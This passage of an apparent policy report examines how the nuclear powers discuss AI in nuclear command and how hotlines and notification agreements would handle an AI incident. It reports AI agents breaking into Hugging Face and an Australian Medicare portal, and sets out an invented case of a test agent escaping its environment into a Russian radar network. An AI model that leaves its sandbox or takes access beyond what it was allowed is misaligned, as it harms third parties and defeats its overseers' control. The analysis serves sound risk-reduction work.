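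Russia chaired the group at the time. China took over later in 2024 and held the Dubai meeting that December. Britain followed in September 2025 and had convened two meetings by the time it reported to the 2026 NPT conference, the second in December 2025. It listed their subjects as nuclear doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps to reduce risk. AI might have come up under any of these, but Britain did not mention it.

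Writing about Britain in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Sahil Shah said in April that the five states had no structured discussion of how AI was changing their strategic relations. In their discussions of risk reduction they had mostly described their concerns, and in those on doctrine they had mostly given formal presentations. Russia, and to a lesser extent China, had resisted new measures, though both had recently become more willing to discuss particular tools. But Britain had also been cautious about widening the agenda or inviting more senior officials, so Russia was not solely to blame for the lack of progress on AI.

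Shah wanted the five to add technologists to their delegations and perhaps create a working group on AI, which would develop minimum standards for human control. To improve discussions of doctrine, he suggested that each government explain how it interprets another's doctrine, and that the other correct any mistakes. They could then walk through an imaginary crisis stage by stage. This method would suit discussions of AI, because a government could say at which stages its officers would rely on software without revealing which software.

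### The American proposal and China's refusal

The United States has been asking for more ambitious talks than the P5 process. At the NPT conference in April 2026, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said his government had proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability and arms control. He argued that all five nuclear-weapon states have disarmament obligations, criticised China for its build-up and accused it of conducting a prohibited nuclear test in 2020. China had between 100 and 200 warheads in 2006 and has more than 600 now, according to SIPRI figures cited by the Spanish broadcaster RTVE in *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026).

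China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, rejected the proposal on 29 April. In remarks quoted by Flatoff and Kimball, he said that "one certain country", clearly meaning the United States, was exaggerating threats to justify spending trillions of dollars on its weapons. He called the proposed talks an attempt to shift that country's "special and primary responsibilities" onto others. China has long held that the United States and Russia should make large cuts to their arsenals before asking it to accept limits.

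China's objection about numbers is reasonable, since the United States and Russia each have about eight times as many warheads. Equal limits would require them to make enormous cuts or allow China to build thousands more weapons. But the disparity is a poor reason to avoid discussing AI in nuclear command. A false alarm is dangerous whatever the size of the arsenal, and the five states could compare safeguards without agreeing on warhead limits. The United States made it easier for China to refuse by combining strategic stability and arms control in one proposal.

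China has proposed a treaty in which the nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Tianjiao Jiang, a participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, writes in another European Leadership Network commentary that China is willing to discuss the treaty's definitions and verification with the other four nuclear-weapon states. He thinks the treaty would make command systems simpler and accidental use less likely. A country that had truly given up first use would have less need for software that recommends a quick strike. However, Countryman complained in 2025 that China had circulated a paper on the idea without discussing its substance with the other four.

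Shah argued that the United States was putting off new limits with Russia indefinitely by insisting on talks among all five nuclear-weapon states. The P5 process also could not host such negotiations, because the five had designed it for consultation.

In November China agreed to a less demanding statement. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published by Xinhua, repeats the 2022 sentence on nuclear war and says the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing proliferation. According to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Xi Jinping also proposed that the three hold regular high-level exchanges and set up a mechanism for crisis communication.

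William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Newsweek that China had avoided committing to a three-way nuclear negotiation it considers unfair (Cole, 2026, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*). A dialogue about risk does not require China to discuss the size of its arsenal, which may explain why in November it accepted talks that sound much like the ones it had refused in April. China could also discuss AI without discussing the size of its arsenal.

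### The United States and Russia after New START

In June 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin started a strategic stability dialogue for officials to prepare for future arms control. The dialogue had two working groups, one of which dealt with weapons and actions that could have strategic effects. AI might have fitted into that group's work, but the United States suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine.

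Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Putin said the two countries had made such agreements when they trusted each other, and that they no longer did. Russia then refused American offers of arms control talks because it would not separate them from the war in Ukraine, the case of issue linkage that worried Lindsay Rand.

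New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year, but Donald Trump did not respond, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible n-policy at summit* (2026). His administration considered the treaty obsolete because it left out China. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to replace the treaty to the war and to American doubts that the US arsenal was large enough to deal with China's build-up.

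The treaty limited the number of weapons and did not regulate software, so its expiry removed no limit on AI. But its inspections and data exchanges had given American and Russian specialists a regular reason to deal with one another. If the two governments now decided to discuss missile-warning software, they would do so without those working relationships.

Trump and Putin held a separate meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their first talks since they met in Alaska in 2025, according to The Straits Times. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to say that a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well. He acknowledged that the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported.

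No official talks between the United States and Russia are therefore known to cover AI. The two countries came closest during the preparations for Shenzhen. Officials from the United States, Russia and China discussed restrictions on AI in nuclear command, according to a South China Morning Post report that cited unnamed sources and was relayed by The Moscow Times in *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). They had turned to subjects on which they might agree after Ukraine and North Korea largely dropped off the agenda. The leaders' declaration does not mention AI, and it is unclear whether the officials failed to agree on a text or never drafted one.

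### Russia's position on AI in nuclear command

The experts at the Geneva centre's June 2024 meeting said that each of the five had already endorsed human responsibility for decisions on nuclear use, either alone or with allies. Russia does not publicly argue that machines should make these decisions, but it opposes putting the principle of human responsibility into documents that other governments have drafted. It told the General Assembly in 2025 that the five should discuss the matter first, and told the NPT conference in 2026 that a reference to human control was unnecessary.

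Before the Shenzhen summit, Russia was also cautious about formal restrictions on command systems because they could limit its military freedom of action, according to Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, a Bulgarian summary of the South China Morning Post report. This account is second-hand, but it fits Russia's record. Russia may also want to avoid questions about Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, if some version of it is still in use.

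Ryabkov has said that a security agreement must cover "all the factors that affect strategic stability", including new military technologies, according to RTVE. This sounds like an invitation to discuss AI, which Russia has reason to worry about after Ukraine's drone attacks. But the phrase also covers weapons that the United States does not want to negotiate over. In May 2026, for example, Putin and Xi said that Trump's planned missile-defence system threatened strategic stability. If Russia insisted on settling missile defence first, the two countries might never get to discussing warning software.

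Russia's argument that the five should go first has a similar weakness, because the P5 process works by consensus and Russia can block an agreement there. The other four could test its sincerity by formally proposing AI as a subject for the next meeting. If Russia refused, it would have a harder time telling the General Assembly to wait for the five.

### The Geneva roundtables

Experts outside government have discussed the subject in more detail. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank based in India, run meetings of such experts from the five countries. The meetings are called the Normandy P5 Initiative, after a 2019 peace manifesto by Nobel laureates and other thinkers. In *P5 Experts on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023), the Strategic Foresight Group stresses that the initiative is separate from the official P5 process. The organisers write the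 meeting summaries, and the participants do not have to agree with everything in them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported all three meetings at which AI was a main subject. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation also supported the first two. An organisation that wants limits on AI has an obvious interest in a project that may recommend them, but this support doesn't discredit the results.

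The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts' Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) covers a meeting in Geneva on 11–13 December 2023 that included one session on AI. The experts recommended that the five nuclear-weapon states declare that a human will always remain in the loop, and suggested that the UN Security Council could endorse the declaration. They wanted the five states to put AI on the agenda of the P5 process, starting at working level, and to tell each other how AI would affect their nuclear doctrines. The report also includes a proposal for a session on AI at the next NPT review conference.

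At the online meeting on 24 June 2024, participants looked more closely at what such a declaration would leave out. The people briefing a leader might use AI to compile their information, and younger staff might trust the AI too much to challenge it. The experts still thought the five states could agree on a joint declaration if they kept it separate from their other disputes. They also called for research into privacy-enhancing technology, which might let governments share some data without revealing the rest.

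A third discussion took place in Geneva on 5–6 December 2024, and the organisers published their summary in February 2025. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) has the most detailed recommendations. They include international standards for testing AI in nuclear command, regular audits within each country, and joint guidelines against systems that could launch a pre-emptive strike based on a prediction. Participants also suggested adding AI terms to the P5 glossary to start the conversation.

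The experts' boldest recommendation was that militaries should not use neural networks at all, because the networks are too unpredictable. Neural networks are the basis of most modern AI, including image recognition and language models. A ban would rule out many systems armed forces are now buying, and rivals could not verify compliance. The experts were more realistic about software that follows explicit rules. They would let it support decisions if officers could compare its output with other sources.

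There is little sign that governments have acted on any of this. The United States and China agreed on their sentence about human control eleven months after the first roundtable, but American officials had been working towards it for a couple of years. Participants at the December 2024 meeting asked the five to assign AI to a new experts' track in the official process, but sixteen months later Shah found no structured work on the subject. The five could take up the glossary proposal most easily, since they have already produced two editions of the glossary and would not have to reveal anything about their systems.

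### Would a joint statement help?

Countryman wants all five states to adopt the American-Chinese principle and put it into practice. Most of the signatures would add little, because France, Britain and the United States made a broader promise together in 2022, and China accepted a narrower one with the United States in 2024. The main gain would be a commitment from Russia, which has not made such a promise with any of the others. If the three leaders in Shenzhen had repeated the 2024 sentence, each of the five would have committed in writing to human control alongside at least one other.

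The five states would probably settle on the narrow version, because each can veto anything more demanding. France, Britain and the United States would then have to make clear that their earlier promise still applied, or the new text could become an excuse to do less.

The January 2022 statement gives some support to both sides of the argument. It did not prevent Russia from making nuclear threats, but the three leaders found it useful enough to repeat in 2026, when they could agree on little else. Countryman himself warns that negotiating joint statements takes time away from explaining positions. A sentence on human control would be worth that time if the five states used it to begin defining the term, but probably not if they did no further work.

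It also would not bind India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The December 2023 roundtable urged the five to consider how to involve these countries, but inviting them into the P5 process would look like accepting them as nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. The five could avoid this by publishing a text that any government can endorse separately. India and Pakistan might agree, since both have already endorsed some version of the principle. Israel would have more difficulty, because endorsing it would come close to admitting that it has nuclear weapons.

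The complaint that the five would be writing rules for themselves is harder to answer. They have an interest in wording that doesn't require them to change anything. Other states could reasonably suspect that a joint statement was meant to replace the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, which asks nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and explain how human control works in practice. The five could reduce this suspicion by submitting their text to the NPT's preparatory committee in 2028, as they planned to do with the glossary at an earlier conference, and answering questions about it there. This would expose them to scrutiny from governments that have no vote in the P5 process, which they have so far been reluctant to accept.

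## Hotlines, notification agreements and an AI incident

The United States and Russia no longer hold regular talks on nuclear weapons, but a duty officer in Washington can still send Moscow a message at any hour. Most of the agreements behind such channels date from the Cold War, and none mentions AI. If an AI agent caused a nuclear scare, governments would have to rely on these agreements, because the United States and China have yet to show that their new incident channel works.

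### The hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. On 12 December the United States proposed direct links between major capitals, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The two governments signed a memorandum the following June.

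The hotline began as a pair of teleprinter terminals on a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link in reserve. Under the memorandum, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Moscow writes in Russian and Washington in English, so the receiving side translates. Each government must ensure "prompt delivery to its head of government" of the messages it receives. In 1984 the two countries added fax machines so that leaders could also send maps and charts, according to the U.S. State Department's account of that year's agreement. The hotline was never a red telephone. Writing is slower than talking, but leaders can consult their advisers before they answer, and no interpreter has to keep up with a tense conversation.

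Unlike the memorandum, the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which the two countries signed in September 1971, obliges them to send messages. Each must tell the other immediately about an accident or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. Under Article 3, they must also do so when a warning system detects unidentified objects or there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". These events need not involve a weapon, but they must be able to create a risk of nuclear war. Urgent messages should normally go by the hotline.

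Article 3 comes closer than any other provision in these agreements to a rule on AI break-ins, and it applies whether a person or a program is interfering. But the victim is the country most likely to see signs of interference, and it decides for itself whether the danger is serious enough to report. The article arguably also requires the country whose software broke in to report it, but only once that country knows. Under Article 5, which covers other unexplained nuclear incidents, a government "may" inform the other but does not have to.

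### The risk reduction centres

The hotline is for heads of government, so it is a poor way to send routine notices. The two countries signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* in 1987 to handle those. According to the U.S. State Department, which published the text, the American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. The centres opened in April 1988. They pass on the notices that other agreements require, and the two governments did not intend them to manage crises.

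Two of the agreement's provisions would suit AI incidents. Either government may send extra messages "as a display of good will", so the United States could already report an AI incident to Russia without further negotiation. The messages are confidential unless both governments agree otherwise, which makes it easier to admit a mistake.

The 1988 agreement on missile launches is a good example of a notification agreement that works. According to the text published by the U.S. State Department, each country must give at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. For an American submarine test, staff in Washington would send a notice in English with the planned date, the part of the ocean the missile will leave from and the coordinates of the area where it should land. Officers in Moscow would translate the notice and pass it to radar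 operators. If the launch slipped by a day or two, the staff would not have to send another notice, because each one is valid for four days. Neither government has to say why it is testing.

The agreements do not govern the last step, from the receiving office to the radar crew, and notices can get lost there. Norway used ordinary diplomatic channels to tell Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995. The notice never reached the radar operators, who thought the rocket might be an American submarine missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase.

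In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the system to cyber incidents. According to a White House fact sheet, the centres would carry "formal inquiries about cybersecurity incidents of national concern". The presidents' joint statement, archived by The American Presidency Project, is slightly broader and allows "urgent communications" that could prevent a misunderstanding. The two countries' computer emergency teams would also exchange technical details of malicious software, and a secure voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

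The Obama administration used the centres' link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The voice line had a weaker basis because it depended on one official, the coordinator, whose post the first Trump administration abolished in 2018. In April 2022 a Russian official said that the United States had closed the two countries' channel on cybersecurity. It is unclear whether he meant all of the 2013 arrangements or only the expert talks that Joe Biden and Putin had started in 2021.

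The centres have also lost most of their regular work. The American one handled about 24,000 notifications under New START, according to Opatowski. The day before that treaty expired in February 2026, The Washington Times (2026) quoted the analyst Mark Schneider as saying of it, "We don't get notifications." The 1988 agreement is separate, has no end date, and requires a year's notice of withdrawal. Russia promised in 2023 to keep observing it. According to Dziennik.pl's Polish news report *Rosyjskie wojsko przeprowadziło test nowego strategicznego pocisku balistycznego*, Russia tested its new Sarmat missile after New START expired, and the Kremlin's spokesman said Russia had warned the United States and other countries beforehand. He did not name the channel, but the 1988 agreement requires this kind of warning.

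### China, India and Pakistan

The widest arrangement is the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, a voluntary code under which 138 states promise to notify one another of ballistic missile and space launches. Governments send their notices to a contact point run by Austria, where the other members can read them. Each notice gives the class of missile, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. China is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states outside the Code. India joined in 2016, but Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not.

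The 41 governments that called for launch notices in August 2026 asked for the same four details, according to RIA Novosti's *США и еще 40 стран призвали заранее уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). They also asked for a 24-hour deadline, which the Code lacks, and clear warnings to pilots and ships. Russia's foreign ministry called the appeal baseless and said it was not addressed to Moscow, the Russian magazine Profil reported. That is a fair answer if Russia is still notifying the United States under the 1988 agreement. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it doesn't seem to object to formal notice in principle, since it has had an agreement with Russia since 2009 and the two extended it for ten years in 2020.

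The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and a telephone line between their defence ministries in 2008. To use the defence line, one ministry asks for a call and the other decides whether to accept, whereas the American-Russian system sends written messages that arrive whether or not the recipient wants them.

India and Pakistan have military and diplomatic hotlines and two notification agreements. The 2005 agreement requires each country to give at least three days' notice before a five-day period in which it may test a ballistic missile. The 2007 agreement requires each to immediately report a nuclear weapons accident that could spread radioactive fallout or start a nuclear war. Neither agreement covers cruise missiles as such or mentions interference with warning systems.

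| Arrangement | What it carries | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian hotline (1963) | Written messages between leaders | Exists, but the Kremlin said in November 2024 that it was not in use |
| US–Soviet accidents agreement (1971) | Immediate notice of nuclear accidents and of interference with missile warning | No announced withdrawal |
| Risk reduction centres (1987) | Notices under other agreements, and voluntary messages | Both centres exist, with much less traffic |
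| US–Soviet launch agreement (1988) | 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches | Apparently still observed |
| US–Russian cyber measures (2013) | Inquiries and warnings about cyber incidents | Unclear |
| Hague Code (2002) | Notice of missile and space launches | Operating, without China |
| US–Chinese defence phone line (2008) | Calls that both ministries accept | Exists |
| Indian–Pakistani missile test agreement (2005) | Three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | No announced withdrawal |
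| Indian–Pakistani accidents agreement (2007) | Immediate notice of nuclear weapons accidents | Unclear, since the extension announced in 2017 was for five years |

### When governments had something to say

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu, killing no one. The missile spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace, so a phone call could hardly have arrived before it landed. India did not call afterwards either. Pakistan announced the crash the next day, and India admitted on 11 March that it had fired the missile by mistake during maintenance. It later dismissed three officers for not following procedures.

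India had broken neither agreement. The missile was not ballistic, nobody had planned a test, and India treats the BrahMos as a conventional weapon. A rule requiring notice of any missile that crosses the border by accident could close this gap, but getting an embarrassed government to call would be harder. The same military hotline worked well in May 2025, when both governments wanted to talk after four days of fighting and a Pakistani general used it to agree with his Indian counterpart to stop.

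On 4 February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined. Its defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The line was working, but China had the right to refuse a call and did so in protest. A message channel like the risk reduction centres would at least have delivered the American explanation.

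China's missile tests are a less clear-cut case. Before China fired a long-range missile into the Pacific on 25 September 2024, it gave the United States some advance notice, which the Pentagon welcomed. Japan said it had received none. When China tested again in July 2026, it told several countries only hours beforehand. Perry World House counts this as China's third such test in the Pacific, after those of the 1980s and 2024. A few hours' notice is enough for a radar crew to recognise the launch as a test, if the notice reaches them. But China decides each time whom to tell and how early, so neighbours that have received no notice cannot assume that no test is planned.

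### An invented incident

In this fictional case, an American company is testing an autonomous AI agent when the agent leaves its test environment and enters a maintenance network connected to a Russian missile-warning radar. The company finds out after the same interval as in a real incident from July 2026.

| Time | What happens in the invented case | What the agreements require |
|---|---|---|
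| Day 1, 02:00 | The agent enters the network. Nobody notices. | Nothing, because no government knows |
| Day 1, 05:00 | The radar's status reports become unreliable. Technicians find an intruder and trace it to computers in the United States. | Russia must notify the United States immediately if it sees a risk of nuclear war (1971) |
| Day 1, 06:00 | Russia sends an inquiry through the centres. | The 2013 measures allow the inquiry but set no deadline for a reply |
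| Day 1, 10:00 | The White House asks the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, then replies that the United States is not responsible. | Nothing obliges it to ask companies |
| Day 3 | The intrusion stops. Russia has put some of its forces on higher alert. | Russia need not announce the alert |
| Day 10 | The company finds that its agent was probably responsible and tells the US government. | The United States may send a goodwill message (1987) |

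The worst moment is the American reply on the first morning. Officials believe their denial, but Russia has evidence that the intruder came from the United States. Its analysts could easily conclude that Washington is lying and that someone is testing how to blind the radar before an attack. Russia may then take the correction on day 10 for a cover story.

The first decision in the case is difficult. To meet its duty under the 1971 agreement, Russia would have to reveal that the radar is unreliable and that it has spotted the intruder. If it suspects an attack, it has good reason to hide both. It could send a vague inquiry instead, but the United States would then have little to search for. The leaders' hotline would be faster and carry more authority than the centres, but the American president would still have nothing better to say.

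The launch agreements require nothing here, since nobody has launched a missile, but they could still affect how Russian officers interpret what they see on their screens. If the intrusion corrupted the data and made a missile appear, officers in Moscow would check whether Washington had announced a test. If they found no notice, they would have one more reason to take the false warning seriously.

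New START's expiry makes this worse. Under the treaty, each side promised not to interfere with the satellites and sensors the other used to monitor it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* argues that this promise also gave both countries some confidence that nobody was attacking their early-warning systems, and that analysts who saw interference today could suspect an attack. The promise would not have stopped the agent, but it would have given Russian analysts some reason to consider an accident.

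If the radar were Chinese, China would have no duty to report the interference and the United States would have no duty to explain it, because the two countries have no counterpart to the 1971 agreement. They could use the presidents' hotline, ask for a call between defence ministers or try the new incident channel. If the network belonged to India or Pakistan, their agreements with each other would not help with an American intruder. Even if the agent came from the other country, the 2007 agreement would cover only accidents involving nuclear weapons.

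### Reporting what nobody knows yet

A developer could plausibly take ten days to discover that its own agents had carried out an attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had likely carried it out. If Hugging Face had been a missile-warning network, the US government could have denied responsibility in good faith for more than a week.

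The Australian case took much longer. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. The company may have spent some of that time investigating the incident rather than unaware of it, but Australia could not respond until it knew. Both delays happened between friendly countries or private companies, with no armed forces on alert and little reason to suspect an act of war.

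Every agreement described above assumes that a government knows what its own forces are doing or can find out by asking them. That assumption was reasonable for missiles but is a poor one for AI agents run by companies, and a faster hotline would not give governments the missing information.

Requiring developers by law to report incidents would help with part of the problem. California already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, so the law would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find out. The law's definition of a critical safety incident also focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, which a quiet intrusion into a foreign network might not involve. California also cannot notify Moscow, so a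 national rule would have to send the report to an office that can reach the White House and the risk reduction centre within an hour.

It would be more useful to require companies to keep records of what their agents connect to, and to search those records quickly when the government asks. In the invented case, the White House could then have passed the details of the Russian inquiry to the main developers on the first morning, and one of them might have found the agent by the afternoon. For the search to succeed, Russia would have had to share the time of the intrusion and the addresses it came from, technical details of the kind that the computer emergency teams agreed to exchange in 2013.

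This remedy also has limits. Anyone with enough computing power can run an agent built on an openly published model, and the model's developer may never learn what the agent did. The duty to report would have to fall on whoever operates the agent, and a criminal group would ignore it. Companies might also report every trivial error to protect themselves, but fixed formats could keep the volume manageable, as they did when the American centre handled thousands of New START notices.

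A fixed format would help with AI incidents too. Besides the basic facts of the event, the message should include a line for what the sender has not yet established and when it will write again, which a launch notice doesn't need. On the first morning of the invented case, Washington could have written that it knew of no government operation, was asking companies and would report again by evening. That would have been as truthful as the denial and much less likely to look like a lie later.

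Governments built a similar system for reactor accidents after Chernobyl in 1986, when Sweden detected the radiation before the Soviet Union admitted to the accident. Five months later, they adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which requires the agency to keep an up-to-date list of national authorities to contact. Such a list for AI incidents would be inexpensive and could include the nuclear-armed states that have no hotline with one another. However, a rival would have to take the sender's word that an intrusion was accidental, while other countries can detect radiation with their own instruments. Governments would therefore do well to start by reporting minor incidents, so that a warning centre's first message about AI does not concern a serious one.

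China has a more basic objection to relying on such tools. It told other NPT members in a 2023 paper, quoted by Opatowski, that "crisis prevention should take precedence over crisis management". This is good advice about AI agents, because a message that arrives on day 10 is far less useful than a barrier that keeps the agent out on day 1. But barriers fail, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) warns that no nuclear-armed state can assume its command and warning systems are free of compromised components, and that technical security alone cannot provide enough confidence in them.

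Washington and Moscow could begin most easily, because the 1987 agreement requires staff from the two centres to meet at least once a year. At a meeting, they could draft an AI-incident message and test it with an invented case. China would need a new arrangement. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen might produce one, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders gave no time frame for it.
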